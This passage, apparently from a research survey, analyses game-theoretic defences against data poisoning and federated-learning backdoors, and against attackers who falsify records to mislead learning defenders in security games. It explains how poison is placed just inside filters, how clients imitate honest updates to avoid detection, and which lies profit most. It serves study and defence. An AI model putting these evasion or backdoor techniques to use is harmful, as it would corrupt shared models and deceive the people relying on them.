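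Repetition makes the bargain possible because the defender can punish an attacker who breaks it. The bargain also requires that neither side know which round is the last. Otherwise, the attacker would break it in that round, the defender would expect this and filter strictly, and the same reasoning would make the bargain fail in every earlier round.

The researchers' "tit-for-tat" rule starts with a loose threshold and switches permanently to a strict one if the data quality in any round falls too far. (Game theorists usually call this a grim trigger, because ordinary tit-for-tat forgives an opponent who returns to cooperating.) Let *g* be the attacker's gain per round from breaking the truce and *g* − δ the gain from keeping it. A gain in the next round is worth *d* times as much as one now, and a breach goes unnoticed with probability *p*. The attacker's total gains are:

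- keeping the truce: (*g* − δ)/(1 − *d*)
- breaking it until caught: *g*/(1 − *dp*)

The attacker therefore keeps the truce if δ is less than *g* × *d*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *dp*). With *g* = 10 and *d* = 0.9, an attacker who gets away with half of all breaches will give up as much as 8.2 per round to keep the truce, while one who gets away with 99% will give up only 0.8.

Random variation in the data can also end the truce by accident. If 2% of honest rounds look like breaches, the truce has only a 13% chance of lasting 100 rounds. The "elastic" rule therefore moves the threshold a little after each round instead of ending cooperation. With a base threshold at the 90th percentile, the rules for the next round are:

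- threshold = 90 + *k* × (last position of the poison − 91)
- position of the poison = 87 + *k* × (last threshold − 90)

A larger *k* means a stronger reaction. With *k* = 0.5, the threshold settles at about 87.3 and the poison at 85.7. With *k* = 0.1, they settle at about 89.6 and 87.0.

The claims about equilibrium are less well supported than these calculations. The researchers assume that the game follows the principle of least action from physics. They deduce that each player's payoff grows at a constant rate in equilibrium, and that under the elastic rule the payoffs swing back and forth forever, like two weights joined by a spring. But game theory doesn't require players to follow this principle, and the elastic rule they tested settles down. The condition for keeping the truce is better supported because it only compares the attacker's two total gains.

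### Results against fixed thresholds

The researchers trained a support vector machine on 600 examples, with an attack ratio of 0.4 and a base threshold at the 95th percentile.

| Defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No poison | 96.8% |
| No filter | 95.5% |
| Fixed threshold, poison placed at random in the top 10% | 95.1% |
| Fixed threshold, poison just inside it | 94.9% |
| Tit-for-tat | 96.1% |
| Elastic, *k* = 0.1 | 95.6% |
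| Elastic, *k* = 0.5 | 95.7% |

Both fixed thresholds did worse than no filter. Tit-for-tat did 0.6 points better than no filter, but on a dataset this small that gain amounts to at most about four examples. In separate tests that grouped similar examples into clusters, the adaptive rules clearly beat the fixed ones when the attack ratio was between 0.2 and 0.5. When the ratio was at most 0.01, not filtering worked best.

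These comparisons assume that the truce works, because the fixed thresholds faced attackers who exploited them, while the adaptive rules faced attackers who followed the equilibrium strategy. In another test, some attackers departed from the equilibrium by putting all their poison at the 90th percentile, and 22.7% of the data left after filtering was poison under either adaptive rule. When attackers followed the equilibrium, the share was 18.2% under tit-for-tat and 14.4% under the elastic rule. The researchers conclude that attackers do better by following the equilibrium, but less of their poison survived when they did. More extreme poison may do enough extra damage to make up for the difference, but the test didn't measure damage.

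### Poison that spreads through a network

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Design Secure and Resilient Distributed Support Vector Machines*, Zhang and Zhu (2018) studied networks that share training without a central server. Each node fits a classifier to its own data and exchanges parameters with its neighbours until all nodes have the same parameters. The attacker controls some nodes and can shift their training examples by a limited total distance, but incurs a penalty for each value changed.

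The learner can't influence that cost, so Zhang and Zhu can convert the game into an equivalent zero-sum one, as Dritsoula and colleagues did with false alarms. They then split it into a "game of games", in which a local learner plays a local attacker at each compromised node and the exchanged parameters link the results. They prove that, for a network of any shape, the process converges to an equilibrium if a certain saddle point exists.

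The equilibrium mainly predicts how much damage the attack will do, since the learner still fits the altered data. In the experiments, networks with fewer nodes and more links per node were more secure, as were networks in which every node had the same number of links. Within a network, nodes with more training data and fewer links were safer. A link can bring useful corrections to a compromised node, but it can also carry false information to a healthy one.

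In *Game-Theoretic Design of Secure and Resilient Distributed Support Vector Machines with Adversaries*, Zhang and Zhu (2017) turn these findings into defences. They recommend balanced networks and more training data, and add two checks. In the verification method, a node accepts only plausible information from its neighbours. In the rejection method, it also refuses implausible updates to its own classifier, which helps if the node is compromised. In one example, medical centres learn together to diagnose a disease. Altered data at one centre could lead to wrong diagnoses at all of them, and finding the source might mean examining every centre's records.

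### Rehearsing against simulated attackers

Zhang and Zhu assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants and can do. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption for federated learning. The server is the leader and commits to a defence policy, and the follower is an attacker whose type the server doesn't know. The type includes the attacker's aim (general damage or a backdoor), the attack method and details such as the backdoor trigger.

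A server with a list of possible types and their probabilities could choose the policy with the best average result. Suppose there are two equally likely types and a compromise policy scores 65 against each. This policy ignores what the server learns during training. Another policy might score only 55 at first but reach 75 after a few adjustments to the attack actually under way, while the compromise improves only to 70. Li and colleagues look for the policy that does best after adjustment:

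max over θ of the average over attack types ξ of J(θ + η∇J, ξ).

Here θ is the policy, J is the defender's total reward and η∇J is an adjustment based on observed rounds. The attacker responds to the adjusted policy.

The method has two stages:

1. Before real training, the server simulates a small federated system. It starts with 100 or 200 real images, generates more with another model, and uses reinforcement learning to train its policy against many attacks. Some simulated attackers also learn.
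2. During the first 50 or 100 rounds of real training, the server adjusts the policy to what it observes.

In each round, the policy sets the maximum update size, the share of extreme values to trim, and the strength of a defence that modifies the finished model to remove backdoors.

Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, of whom 5 to 20 were hostile for each attack. The IPM and LMP attacks are meant to make the model worse in general. BFL and DBA plant backdoors, and DBA divides the trigger among several clients. NeuroClip is a fixed defence against backdoors. The table shows accuracy after 500 rounds, followed by the success rate of any backdoor.

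| Attack | Trimmed mean | FLTrust | FLTrust and NeuroClip | Adaptive policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPM | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% | 68.6% |
| LMP | 62.2% | 70.7% | 70.8% | 71.1% |
| BFL | 70.3%, 100% | 71.5%, 100% | 71.0%, 10.6% | 71.1%, 1.4% |
| DBA | 69.0%, 77.4% | 70.1%, 80.5% | 66.2%, 99.5% | 67.0%, 28.4% |
| IPM and BFL | 64.2%, 100% | 69.1%, 100% | 68.2%, 2.7% | 69.5%, 0.3% |
| LMP and DBA | 64.4%, 73.1% | 70.1%, 76.2% | 60.3%, 84.2% | 69.3%, 21.4% |

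Against general damage, the adaptive policy was 3 to 9 points more accurate than the trimmed mean but less than half a point more accurate than FLTrust. Its main advantage was against backdoors, which neither of those rules was designed to stop. Adding NeuroClip to FLTrust worked against BFL but not DBA, while the adaptive policy reduced the effect of both attacks.

The policy needed both simulated training and adaptation. Under the IPM attack, a policy trained only in simulation left the model with 12.8% accuracy, little better than guessing among ten classes. Accuracy was 37.6% when the policy adapted without any simulated training.

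Li and colleagues also prove that their learning algorithm reaches a point where neither player gains much from small changes in strategy. The proof assumes that whatever helps the attacker hurts the defender. As in Ou and Samavi's game, this assumption fits attacks that cause general damage better than it fits backdoor attacks.

### When attacking and defending cost money

The game in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* is small enough to solve by hand. As in the earlier example, suppose an attack does damage worth 10 without the defence and 2 with it. The defence then prevents damage worth 8. The costs of attacking and defending determine the equilibrium:

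| Cost of attacking | Cost of defending | Attacker | Defender | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | attacks | defends | 1 | −4 |
| 1 | 9 | attacks | does not defend | 9 | −10 |
| 12 | 2 | does not attack | does not defend | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | attacks 25% of the time | defends 75% of the time | 0 | −2.5 |

In the first row, the attacker gains by attacking even against the defence, and the defence costs less than the damage it prevents. In the second, the defence costs more than the damage it prevents. In the third, the attack costs more than the attacker could gain from it.

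The last row is the earlier example, in which both players randomise. Each player's probability depends on the other's cost. If the cost of attacking rises from 4 to 6, the attacker still attacks 25% of the time, but the defender needs to defend only 50% of the time. If the cost of defending falls from 2 to 1, the defender still defends 75% of the time, but the attacker attacks only 12.5% of the time.

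The defender could do better by committing first. If it credibly announces that it will run the defence slightly more than 75% of the time, attacking becomes unprofitable, so the attacker does not attack. The defender's average loss is then about 1.5, all from running the defence, compared with 2.5 when both players choose at the same time.

In the experiments, vehicles trained a model to recognise false safety messages about other vehicles' positions and movements. At each compromised vehicle, the attacker replaced the most informative values in 10% of the genuine messages with extreme values typical of false ones. These messages kept their "genuine" labels, so the model learned to accept false messages with those values. Without the defence, the attack became more successful as more vehicles were compromised, while accuracy on unaltered messages barely changed. The defence kept the attack's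 success low by relabelling or removing messages labelled genuine that resembled false ones.

### Attacks that nobody listed

All these defenders prepare for attacks they have described or simulated in advance. The vehicular defence fits its attack especially closely. One of its five warning signs is a set of nearly identical messages, which appears because the attack writes the same values into every message it alters. An attacker could weaken that sign by adding a little noise. The game includes only this attack and this defence.

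The trimming game seems more general because of an argument that any distribution of poison is equivalent to a mixture of two positions, but that argument assumes each poisoned value does its damage independently. The attacks by Koh and colleagues worked because the poisoned examples reinforced one another, and distance from the centre doesn't measure that effect.

Li and colleagues prove a bound on how much the defender's result against an unlisted attack can differ from its average result against the simulated ones. The bound depends on how differently the attacks behave, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. At 1, the bound is at least as large as the highest total reward the defender could earn, so it guarantees nothing. Over hundreds of rounds, even small differences between attacks can add up to a value close to 1.

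Their experiments are more encouraging, at least for related attacks. A policy trained against simulated attackers that learn coped with LMP almost as well as a policy that had also seen LMP in training. A policy trained only on fixed attacks adapted slowly to a learning attacker on handwritten digits and failed to adapt on CIFAR-10. It therefore seems better to train against a few strong attackers that adapt than against many known attacks. But when the server didn't know the backdoor's trigger, the backdoor still worked nearly 50% of the time at the end of training. Reconstructing likely triggers during training reduced that rate considerably.

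*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) argues that no single type of defence is enough, because outlier detection and robust aggregation work against backdoors that require large changes to the model, while methods that remove backdoors afterwards work against those that require small changes. An attacker with full information about the system broke existing defences by controlling at most four of 20 clients, and sometimes only one. The researchers tested a combination of both types of defence against this attacker, reasoning that a defence that withstands it should also withstand attackers who know less.

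Defences that judge clients by the model's accuracy have a different weakness. In Twarakavi and Nadendla's game, a hostile client multiplies its honest update by 1 − 2*a*, so it sends a zero update when *a* = 0.5 and the exact reverse when *a* = 1. The server tests each client's model on private images and uses the last five rounds to estimate which clients are hostile. The attacker can't see the server's weights, and balances damage against the risk of losing the server's trust. On handwritten digits, this defence kept accuracy above 99% with up to seven hostile clients out of ten, while accuracy under the median and trimmed mean collapsed at five.

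This test can detect a reversed update because it makes the model worse on ordinary images. A backdoor may not have that effect, and Twarakavi and Nadendla leave backdoors and data poisoning to future work. Their attackers also start with *a* = 0.5, so the experiments don't cover an attacker that behaves honestly until the server trusts it. *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) uses a lightweight verification step to make poisoning unprofitable. The mechanism preserved accuracy when half the clients were hostile, but the paper also leaves backdoors to future work.

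A defence can also model normal behaviour instead of attacks. *GShield* (2025) learns what honest updates look like and flags those that differ, without prior knowledge of the attackers or a clean dataset. This approach needs no list of attacks, but attackers can adapt to it too. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* describes attackers who learn to imitate honest clients, changing the size, direction and timing of their updates until a fixed threshold no longer catches them.

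## Security games that learn from records attackers can falsify

In the games so far, the defender used game theory to decide how to learn or what to do with a classifier's output. In Stackelberg security games, such as the scheduling of airport patrols, the defender often has to learn what attackers want and how they choose targets, because the best random allocation of guards depends on both. The defender usually learns this from past attacks, and attackers who know that can stage attacks to mislead the defender.

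### Guards, targets and payoffs

The defender has fewer guards than targets and chooses *c*ᵢ, the probability that a guard covers target *i*. The attacker watches long enough to learn these probabilities but can't see where the guards are on a given day. If the attacker gains *r*ᵢ from an uncovered target and *p*ᵢ from a covered one (usually a loss), an attack on target *i* is worth

(1 − *c*ᵢ)*r*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ*p*ᵢ.

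The defender's expected payoff has the same form, with its own numbers for each target.

The same structure is used mainly for physical security, though it appeared earlier in the choice of which fraud alerts to inspect, and some researchers want to apply it to computer networks. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) lists scheduling systems at Los Angeles airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service. Other uses include ranger patrols against poachers. The survey *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) calls these systems one of the most successful applications of game theory in the real world.

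Suppose one guard covers target 1 with probability *p* and target 2 otherwise. The attacker gains a target's value, 8 for target 1 and 2 for target 2, if it is uncovered, and nothing if it is covered. The defender loses 1 whenever an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker's expected gain is 8(1 − *p*) from target 1 and 2*p* from target 2, and these are equal at *p* = 0.8. Below 0.8, the attacker chooses target 1, so more coverage there stops more attacks. Above 0.8, the attacker switches to target 2, which the guard covers less than 20% of the time. The defender's best choice is therefore 0.8, or slightly less to make sure the attacker chooses target 1. The attacker then expects to gain 1.6, and 20% of attacks succeed.

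The defender needs the attacker's values to work this out. If the defender's losses were also 8 and 2, the game would be zero-sum, and the defender could calculate *p* = 0.8 from those losses alone.

### Learning how attackers choose

One way to learn the values is to try several patrol schedules and see which target attackers choose under each. This treats attackers as perfectly rational, so a single change of target reveals a lot. Real attackers make mistakes and have incomplete information. Many security games therefore replace the perfectly rational attacker with quantal response, a model that McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. If an attack on target *i* is worth *U*ᵢ, the probability that the attacker chooses it is

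e^(λ*U*ᵢ) / (the sum of e^(λ*U*ⱼ) over all targets *j*).

Attackers choose at random when λ = 0 and choose the best target more often as λ grows. At *p* = 0.7 in the example, the targets are worth 2.4 and 1.4, so attackers with λ = 1 choose target 1 about 73% of the time. To estimate λ, the defender picks the value that makes the recorded attacks most likely.

The estimate can change the patrol considerably. At *p* = 0.8 both targets are worth the same, so attackers who follow quantal response split evenly between them and succeed half the time. If λ is 1, the defender's best *p* is about 0.67, which lowers the success rate to 40%.

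Wildlife protection suits this approach because rangers on patrol record snares and other signs of poaching. In *Taking It for a Test Drive* (2017), Gholami, Ford and colleagues tested a learned model of poaching for five months in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth Protected Area. The model predicted a high rate of poaching in five of the test areas and a low rate in 22.

| Predicted poaching | Areas | Distance patrolled | Signs of poaching found | Signs per 100 km |
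|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 130 km | 15 | 11.6 |
| Low | 22 | 322 km | 4 | 1.2 |

Rangers found signs of poaching more than nine times as often per kilometre in the high-risk areas. That ratio is imprecise because it is based on only 19 finds in total, but it supports the claim that the model could distinguish riskier places from safer ones.

The test compared places rather than ways of patrolling, so it can't show whether randomised patrols from a security game catch more poachers than the rangers' usual routes, or whether fewer animals died. Five months of patrols also show little about how poachers would respond once they noticed where the rangers were going. Airport security schedules are even harder to evaluate, because attacks are so rare that their absence is almost no evidence that a schedule works.

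### What a staged record is worth

Suppose the attacker in the two-target example behaves as if both targets had the same value. The defender concludes that *p* = 0.5 is best. The attacker then attacks target 1 with an expected payoff of 4 instead of 1.6, and half of the attacks succeed instead of a fifth. Choosing target 1 doesn't reveal the deception, because an attacker who valued the targets equally would be indifferent between them at *p* = 0.5.

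To create the false record, the attacker must sometimes pass up the better target. Suppose the defender tests five values of *p* and sets the final *p* midway between the two tested values where the attacker changes target.

| *p* tested | Target 1 is worth | Target 2 is worth | Honest choice | Choice when feigning equal values | Cost of lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
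| 0.55 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.65 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.85 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

An honest attacker changes target between 0.75 and 0.85, which gives *p* = 0.8, while the deceiver changes between 0.45 and 0.55, which gives 0.5. The three lies reduce the deceiver's payoff by 4.5 in total, and each later attack adds 2.4, so the deceiver gains overall if the defender keeps the new schedule for at least two rounds.

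If the defender repeats every test 20 times, the attacker loses 90 by lying and needs 38 later rounds to recover it. In this example, the attacker gains overall from lying when the defender uses the learned schedule for more than three-eighths as long as the testing lasted. The attacker therefore loses least when deceiving a learning method that needs very few observations. Longer tests make lying less attractive, but the defender has to use poor schedules during the tests.

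### The most profitable lie

Most of the early theory leaves this cost out. Gan, Guo and colleagues justify the omission by assuming that learning is quick and the resulting schedule stays in use for many rounds. The cost matters least under those conditions.

*Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games* (Nguyen and Xu, 2019) studies an attacker who can imitate any set of payoffs, as long as an uncovered target always looks better than a covered one. The attacker must keep up the imitation after the defender finishes learning. The defender simply commits to the best schedule against the payoffs it has inferred.

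They prove that, whatever the attacker really wants, the attacker's best lie leads the defender to a maximin strategy, the schedule with the best guaranteed result whichever target the attacker picks. Gan, Guo and colleagues prove the same result independently. A maximin strategy requires no information about the attacker, so the defender has learned nothing useful. In the two-target example, the maximin strategy is *p* = 0.5, which limits the success rate to 50% on either target.

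The reason is that the attacker has to make the chosen target look like the defender's best option. A defender who expects an attack on target 1 won't leave it worse protected than target 2 if moving the guard would help. This limits the schedules the attacker can induce by lying. Of these, the attacker wants the one that protects the chosen target least, which is also the worst one for the defender.

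In an example with one guard and three targets, Nguyen and Xu show that an attacker's lie can remove all protection from a target. If the attacker is honest, the defender covers each target a third of the time, the attacker chooses target 3, and each side gets a payoff of 1/3. The attacker's best lie makes the defender cover target 1 two-thirds of the time, target 2 one-third of the time, and target 3 never. The attacker again chooses target 3 but gets a payoff of 1, while the defender gets 0.

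In a zero-sum security game, the attacker gains nothing by lying, because the defender's best schedule is already the maximin one. The result also depends on the structure of security games. In other Stackelberg games, the follower may do better by pretending to have different preferences. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a follower can always compute optimal or near-optimal fake payoffs.

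Real attackers may not be able to fake everything. Nguyen and Xu also simulated games in which the attacker could shift each payoff only within a limited interval or lie about only some of the targets. Deception still helped the attacker and hurt the defender significantly, and both effects grew as the limits loosened.

As long as the attacker keeps up the pretence, a defender who believes the attacker's best lie still gets the maximin result, so learning from a false record is no worse than not learning at all. It can be worse if the attacker stops pretending. Suppose the attacker in the two-target example acts as if target 1 were worth only 0.5. The defender expects an attack on target 2 and sets *p* at 0.2. If the attacker then attacks target 1 instead, the attack is worth 6.4 and succeeds 80% of the time. A defender who had ignored the records and used *p* = 0.5 would have lost less.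 Gan, Guo and colleagues exclude such a switch because the defender would notice it, but that may not deter an attacker who needs only one success.

### Answering the lie with a different schedule

The defender can commit in advance to a policy that assigns a schedule to every type of attacker it might infer from the records, instead of always playing the best schedule against the inferred type. An attacker who knows the policy then chooses which type to imitate.

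A small adjustment can remove the incentive to deceive. When the records suggest equal values, the defender can cover target 1 with probability 0.50 and target 2 with probability 0.49, leaving the guard idle the rest of the time. An attacker who values the targets equally would then choose target 2, so a deceiver imitating one must do the same and gets only 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, less than the 1.6 from honest behaviour. If the attacker really does value the targets equally, the defender loses very little, since 51% of attacks succeed instead of 50%.

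*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to a poacher whose preferences change with black-market prices. A ranger can patrol one of two areas. A type A poacher strongly prefers area 1, a type B poacher values both areas equally, and each type is equally likely. The ranger's payoff is 1 for catching the poacher in area 1, 0.99 for a catch in area 2, and −1 for a miss.

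Against an honest type A poacher, the ranger patrols area 1 three-quarters of the time and gets a payoff of 0.5. Against type B, the ranger splits patrols evenly and gets 0. But type A gains by imitating type B, so every poacher looks like type B and the ranger always gets 0. The ranger can fix this by patrolling area 1 very slightly more than half the time when the poacher looks like type B. Type B then goes to area 2, which lowers the ranger's payoff by only 0.005. To keep imitating type B, type A would also have to go to area 2, where it would do worse than by being honest. The ranger's average payoff rises from 0 to 0.2475.

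Gan, Xu and colleagues prove that in general Stackelberg games, even getting reasonably close to the best policy is NP-hard when there are many possible types. Security games are easier. For a finite list of types, Gan, Guo and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm whose policy makes honesty the attacker's best choice.

The researchers measure a policy by its efficiency. For each attacker type, they calculate the defender's payoff as a share of what it would have been against an honest attacker, and the lowest share is the policy's efficiency. In simulations with randomly generated attacker types, the defender lost very little by ignoring deception. But when the researchers always included one type whose payoffs were the exact opposite of the defender's, every other type wanted to imitate it, and a defender who ignored deception did much worse. The best policy sometimes recovered nearly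 the whole loss.

The benefit of this defence therefore depends on which lies the defender would believe. A defender with good reason to rule out a zero-sum attacker may have little to fear, but defenders in security naturally suspect that an attacker simply wants to do harm. For cases where the defender can't list the possible types, Gan, Guo and colleagues suggest making it uncertain which of several equally good targets the attacker will have to choose. This did fairly well in the same simulations, but it lacks the exact method's guarantee.

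All of these policies assume that the attacker keeps acting like the type it is pretending to be. In the two-target example, the deceiver could still attack target 1 at *p* = 0.50 and get a payoff of 4, but this would reveal the deception.

### Lying early in a repeated game

*Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) models an attacker who loses something by lying and can stop lying at any time. The attacker has one of several types, and the defender starts with a probability for each. After every attack, the defender updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule and chooses a new allocation of resources. To pass as another type, the attacker must attack a target with a lower payoff in that round, and it has a fixed number of rounds to recover the loss.

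In the main model, the players move at the same time in each round. The defender responds to deception by playing an equilibrium strategy, which already allows for the chance that an early attack was meant to mislead. In simulated games of two or three rounds, attackers used deception most when the defender was unsure of their type. If the defender was already nearly certain, one odd attack couldn't change that belief much. Attackers also used deception more when there were more targets and less when there were nearly enough guards to cover them all.

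The researchers then compared three cases in games with three rounds, five targets and two attacker types. When the attacker lied and the defender assumed honesty, the attacker gained and the defender lost significantly compared with a game in which nobody lied. When the defender allowed for lying, most of that gain and loss disappeared. But the calculation took more than 24 minutes for games of this size.

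A theorem in the same paper limits what the two-target example can show. It covers repeated games with two targets, one guard and two attacker types, in which the attacker sees the defender's probabilities before each attack. If the defender picks a definite schedule for each round and every caught attacker suffers a loss, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker never lies. The deceiver in the example profits because the defender assumes the record is truthful. The deceiver also loses nothing when caught, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the example. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues leave open how far the result extends to more targets and types.

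### One deceiver among many attackers

Rangers usually can't tell which poacher set a snare, so they fit one model to everybody's attacks. In *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games*, Nguyen, Sinha and He (2021) consider a group of attackers who honestly follow quantal response, plus one fully rational attacker who tries to deceive the defender. The defender knows the payoffs and needs to learn only the quantal response parameter λ. The deceiver can add attacks up to a fixed share of the honest ones but can't change what the others do.

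Suppose the honest attackers in the two-target example make 100 attacks while *p* is 0.7, 73 of them on target 1. The defender correctly estimates λ at about 1. If the deceiver adds 25 attacks on target 2, the counts become 73 and 52, and the estimate falls to 0.34, which makes the attackers look much less careful than they are.

Here the lie moves the defender's best *p* only from 0.67 to 0.65, whereas faking equal values moved it from 0.8 to 0.5. But Nguyen, Sinha and He simulated games with 40 targets, where a misjudged λ affects many coverage probabilities at once, and found that the deceiver gained significantly and the defender lost. The effect grew with the deceiver's share of the attacks. The defender in these simulations did not try to correct for the deception.

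*Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games* (Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, 2021) adds a correction. A defender who knows that up to 25 of the 125 recorded attacks may be fake can estimate what the honest record might have looked like. If all 25 fakes were on target 2, the honest counts were 73 and 27, and λ is about 1. If all 25 were on target 1, the honest counts were 48 and 52, and λ is about 0. The true λ lies somewhere in that range.

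Butler and colleagues narrow the range by considering which fakes the deceiver would want to add. They prove that when the deceiver plays optimally, a higher true λ never leads to a lower learned λ. The values of λ that could have produced the defender's estimate therefore form a single interval, and binary search can find its ends. The defender then commits to the schedule that does best against the worst λ in the interval, while allowing for the deceiver, who will attack the most valuable target once learning is over.

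In tests on more than 200 simulated games per setting, the correction significantly raised the defender's payoff and lowered the deceiver's. It also made the defender's payoff fall gradually rather than steeply as the share of fake attacks rose.

The method has two weak points. The defender must know the deceiver's share of the attacks, which is as hard to find out as the poisoning budget in a certified defence. The method also assumes that the deceiver expects the defender to trust the data. An attacker who anticipates the correction might choose different fakes, and the interval could then miss the true λ. Butler and colleagues defend this assumption with evidence that people rarely reason more than a few steps ahead, but that evidence comes from ordinary players, not professional criminals or intelligence services.

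### Defenders who count past attacks

Two papers from 2026 study defenders who keep learning and respond to how often different events have happened. A simple defender of this kind guards whichever of two targets attackers have hit more often. An attacker who knows this always hits the other one. After 100 rounds, the defender has stopped almost no attacks, although guarding the same target every round would have stopped about half. A learner's shortfall against the best fixed choice is called regret, and here it grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

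*Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) constructs a sequence like this for security games with several types of attacker. The sequence keeps the past performance of two of the defender's strategies almost equal, so a defender who follows past frequencies repeatedly picks the wrong one. Other algorithms limit regret against any sequence of attacks, but only by treating the attacker as a worst-case opponent. Gan, Guo and colleagues consider this assumption too pessimistic and see their own policies as a compromise between it and blind trust.

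Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, define a "deception bonus" for games against learners that count past actions. It is the extra payoff from the best deceptive plan compared with the best fixed mixed strategy. They prove that when the learner always plays the best reply to past frequencies, even approximating the best deceptive payoff is NP-hard. This offers defenders little protection, because the proof concerns the hardest games and an attacker can profit without finding the best lie. In the two-target example, a five-row table was enough to find a profitable lie.

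### How this differs from poisoning a classifier

Nguyen, Sinha and He, as well as Butler and colleagues, compare false attack records to poisoning. But a spammer can send another hundred messages for almost nothing, while a poacher who sets snares in a poor hunting area loses time and equipment, catches fewer animals, and may be arrested. These losses and risks limit how much an attacker can falsify, and the defender can increase them by learning over a longer period or guarding the targets that a deceiver would have to attack.

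Deceptive attack records, however, are harder to clean. The snares are real and rangers have recorded them correctly, but the defender infers the wrong motive from them. A filter that removes unusual examples has little basis for detecting the deception, because the deceiver behaves exactly as another plausible attacker would. The policies of Gan and colleagues aim to ensure that attackers gain nothing by deceiving the defender, rather than to identify the deception.

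A defender in a security game who knows what its own targets are worth can also fall back on a maximin schedule, which it can calculate without any attack records. A spam filter has no such fallback, because it can't tell spam from legitimate mail without trustworthy training data. Learning is worth the risk only if it is likely to improve on the maximin schedule, and it can't when attacker and defender have exactly opposite interests. It can help a great deal when their interests aren't exactly opposed, as with poachers, but those are also the cases in which attackers gain by hiding what they want.

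The evidence that such lies would work comes from theorems and from simulated games with invented payoffs. None of these studies reports a real attacker who falsified a record. Such falsification would be hard to detect, because a successful deceiver looks like an honest attacker with different preferences.

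## What the information-security surveys claim and what their sources show

Security games were used in practice at airports and wildlife parks, and researchers soon cited this as a reason to apply game theory to computer security. Between 2015 and 2021, several survey articles and two edited books extended the argument to computer networks and learned classifiers, although the evidence did not fully support it.

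### From airports to computer networks

In *From physical security to cybersecurity*, Sinha, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) argue that people who defend computers, like airport police, can't protect everything at once and face attackers who can study the defence before acting.

For physical security, Sinha and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence, including simulations, mock attack teams and expert opinion. One of the most direct is a field trial on Los Angeles metro trains. Over 21 days, patrols following a game-theoretic schedule caught significantly more fare evaders than patrols following a uniformly random schedule supplemented with up-to-date human intelligence. The trial compared two ways of patrolling, which the poaching test in Uganda did not.

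Predicting how people respond to patrols was harder. In 46 weeks of experiments, paid participants played poachers in an online game. The behavioural model behind PAWS, a system for planning ranger patrols, did poorly in every round, and a simpler model did better. The researchers then developed a new model that outperformed both.

For computer security, Sinha and colleagues offer three "potential applications":

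- choosing which data packets on a network to inspect closely
- deciding how many honeypots, or fake machines that attract attackers, to install
- deciding which accesses to private records to audit and how severely to punish violations

All three involve dividing limited resources, as airport patrols do. They are little help in deciding how to train a spam filter, because none of them includes a classifier that learns from data.

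Sinha and colleagues also concede that researchers choose a game for a computer-security problem mainly by intuition, with little data to check their choice. That choice can determine the result. For example, in the repeated filtering games described earlier, a truce is possible if losing genuine data hurts only the defender, but not if each loss also counts as a gain for the attacker.

### Security games without guards

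A year later, Vorobeychik argued in *Adversarial AI* that the main conceptual advance of security games was to have the defender move first and the attacker respond. The idea can therefore apply where there are no guards or targets. Vorobeychik's three examples are classifiers, sharing private records and designing vaccines against mutating viruses.

Suppose a hospital shares patient records after removing some details. A recipient who wants to identify a patient will try only if the chance of success, multiplied by the gain, exceeds the cost. If identifying a patient is worth 100 and an attempt costs 5, the hospital can deter attempts by removing enough detail to keep the chance of success below 5%.

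For classifiers, Vorobeychik considers only evasion. As in the 2018 paper by Li and Vorobeychik, the defender uses the malicious training examples to infer what attackers want, then prepares for the disguises they would use. This works only if the training data are genuine. A spammer who plans to sell medicine could first send a lot of spam about watches, and the defender would prepare for the wrong disguises.

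The evidence for this method comes from Vorobeychik's own experiments with Li. In them, it was significantly more robust to evasion than the alternatives but slightly less accurate when nobody tried to evade it. The deployments Vorobeychik mentions are in homeland security and sustainability, not machine learning.

### A survey that starts from evasion

In *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning* (online 2018, print 2019), Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi reviewed games designed specifically for classifiers. They say most of the research addresses attacks that disguise an input after training. They argue that these attacks are easier and more practical than poisoning, which often requires privileged access to the training data and labels. They point out that the defender in Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 spam game assumes an uncorrupted training set.

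Their point about access fits a private dataset that employees collect and label, but it fits less well when the data come from the public. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes required only ordinary emails, and outsiders could poison some web image datasets by buying expired domain names.

Zhou and colleagues draw three recommendations from the games:

- Use features that are costly for attackers to change.
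- Make the classifier conservative, so that slightly altered malicious inputs still fall on the malicious side of the boundary.
- Randomise the boundary.

On the second point, they cite their own experiments with two kinds of simulated attacker. A "free-range" attacker can change an input to anything valid, while a "restrained" attacker avoids changes that would ruin the input's malicious purpose. Preparing for free-range attacks lowered accuracy when the real attacks were mild, but preparing for restrained attacks worked well however severe the real attacks were.

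These recommendations mainly concern inputs that arrive after training. Zhou and colleagues also suggest retraining a classifier periodically on new malicious samples to keep it conservative. Retraining gives an attacker who can alter the training data more chances to influence the classifier.

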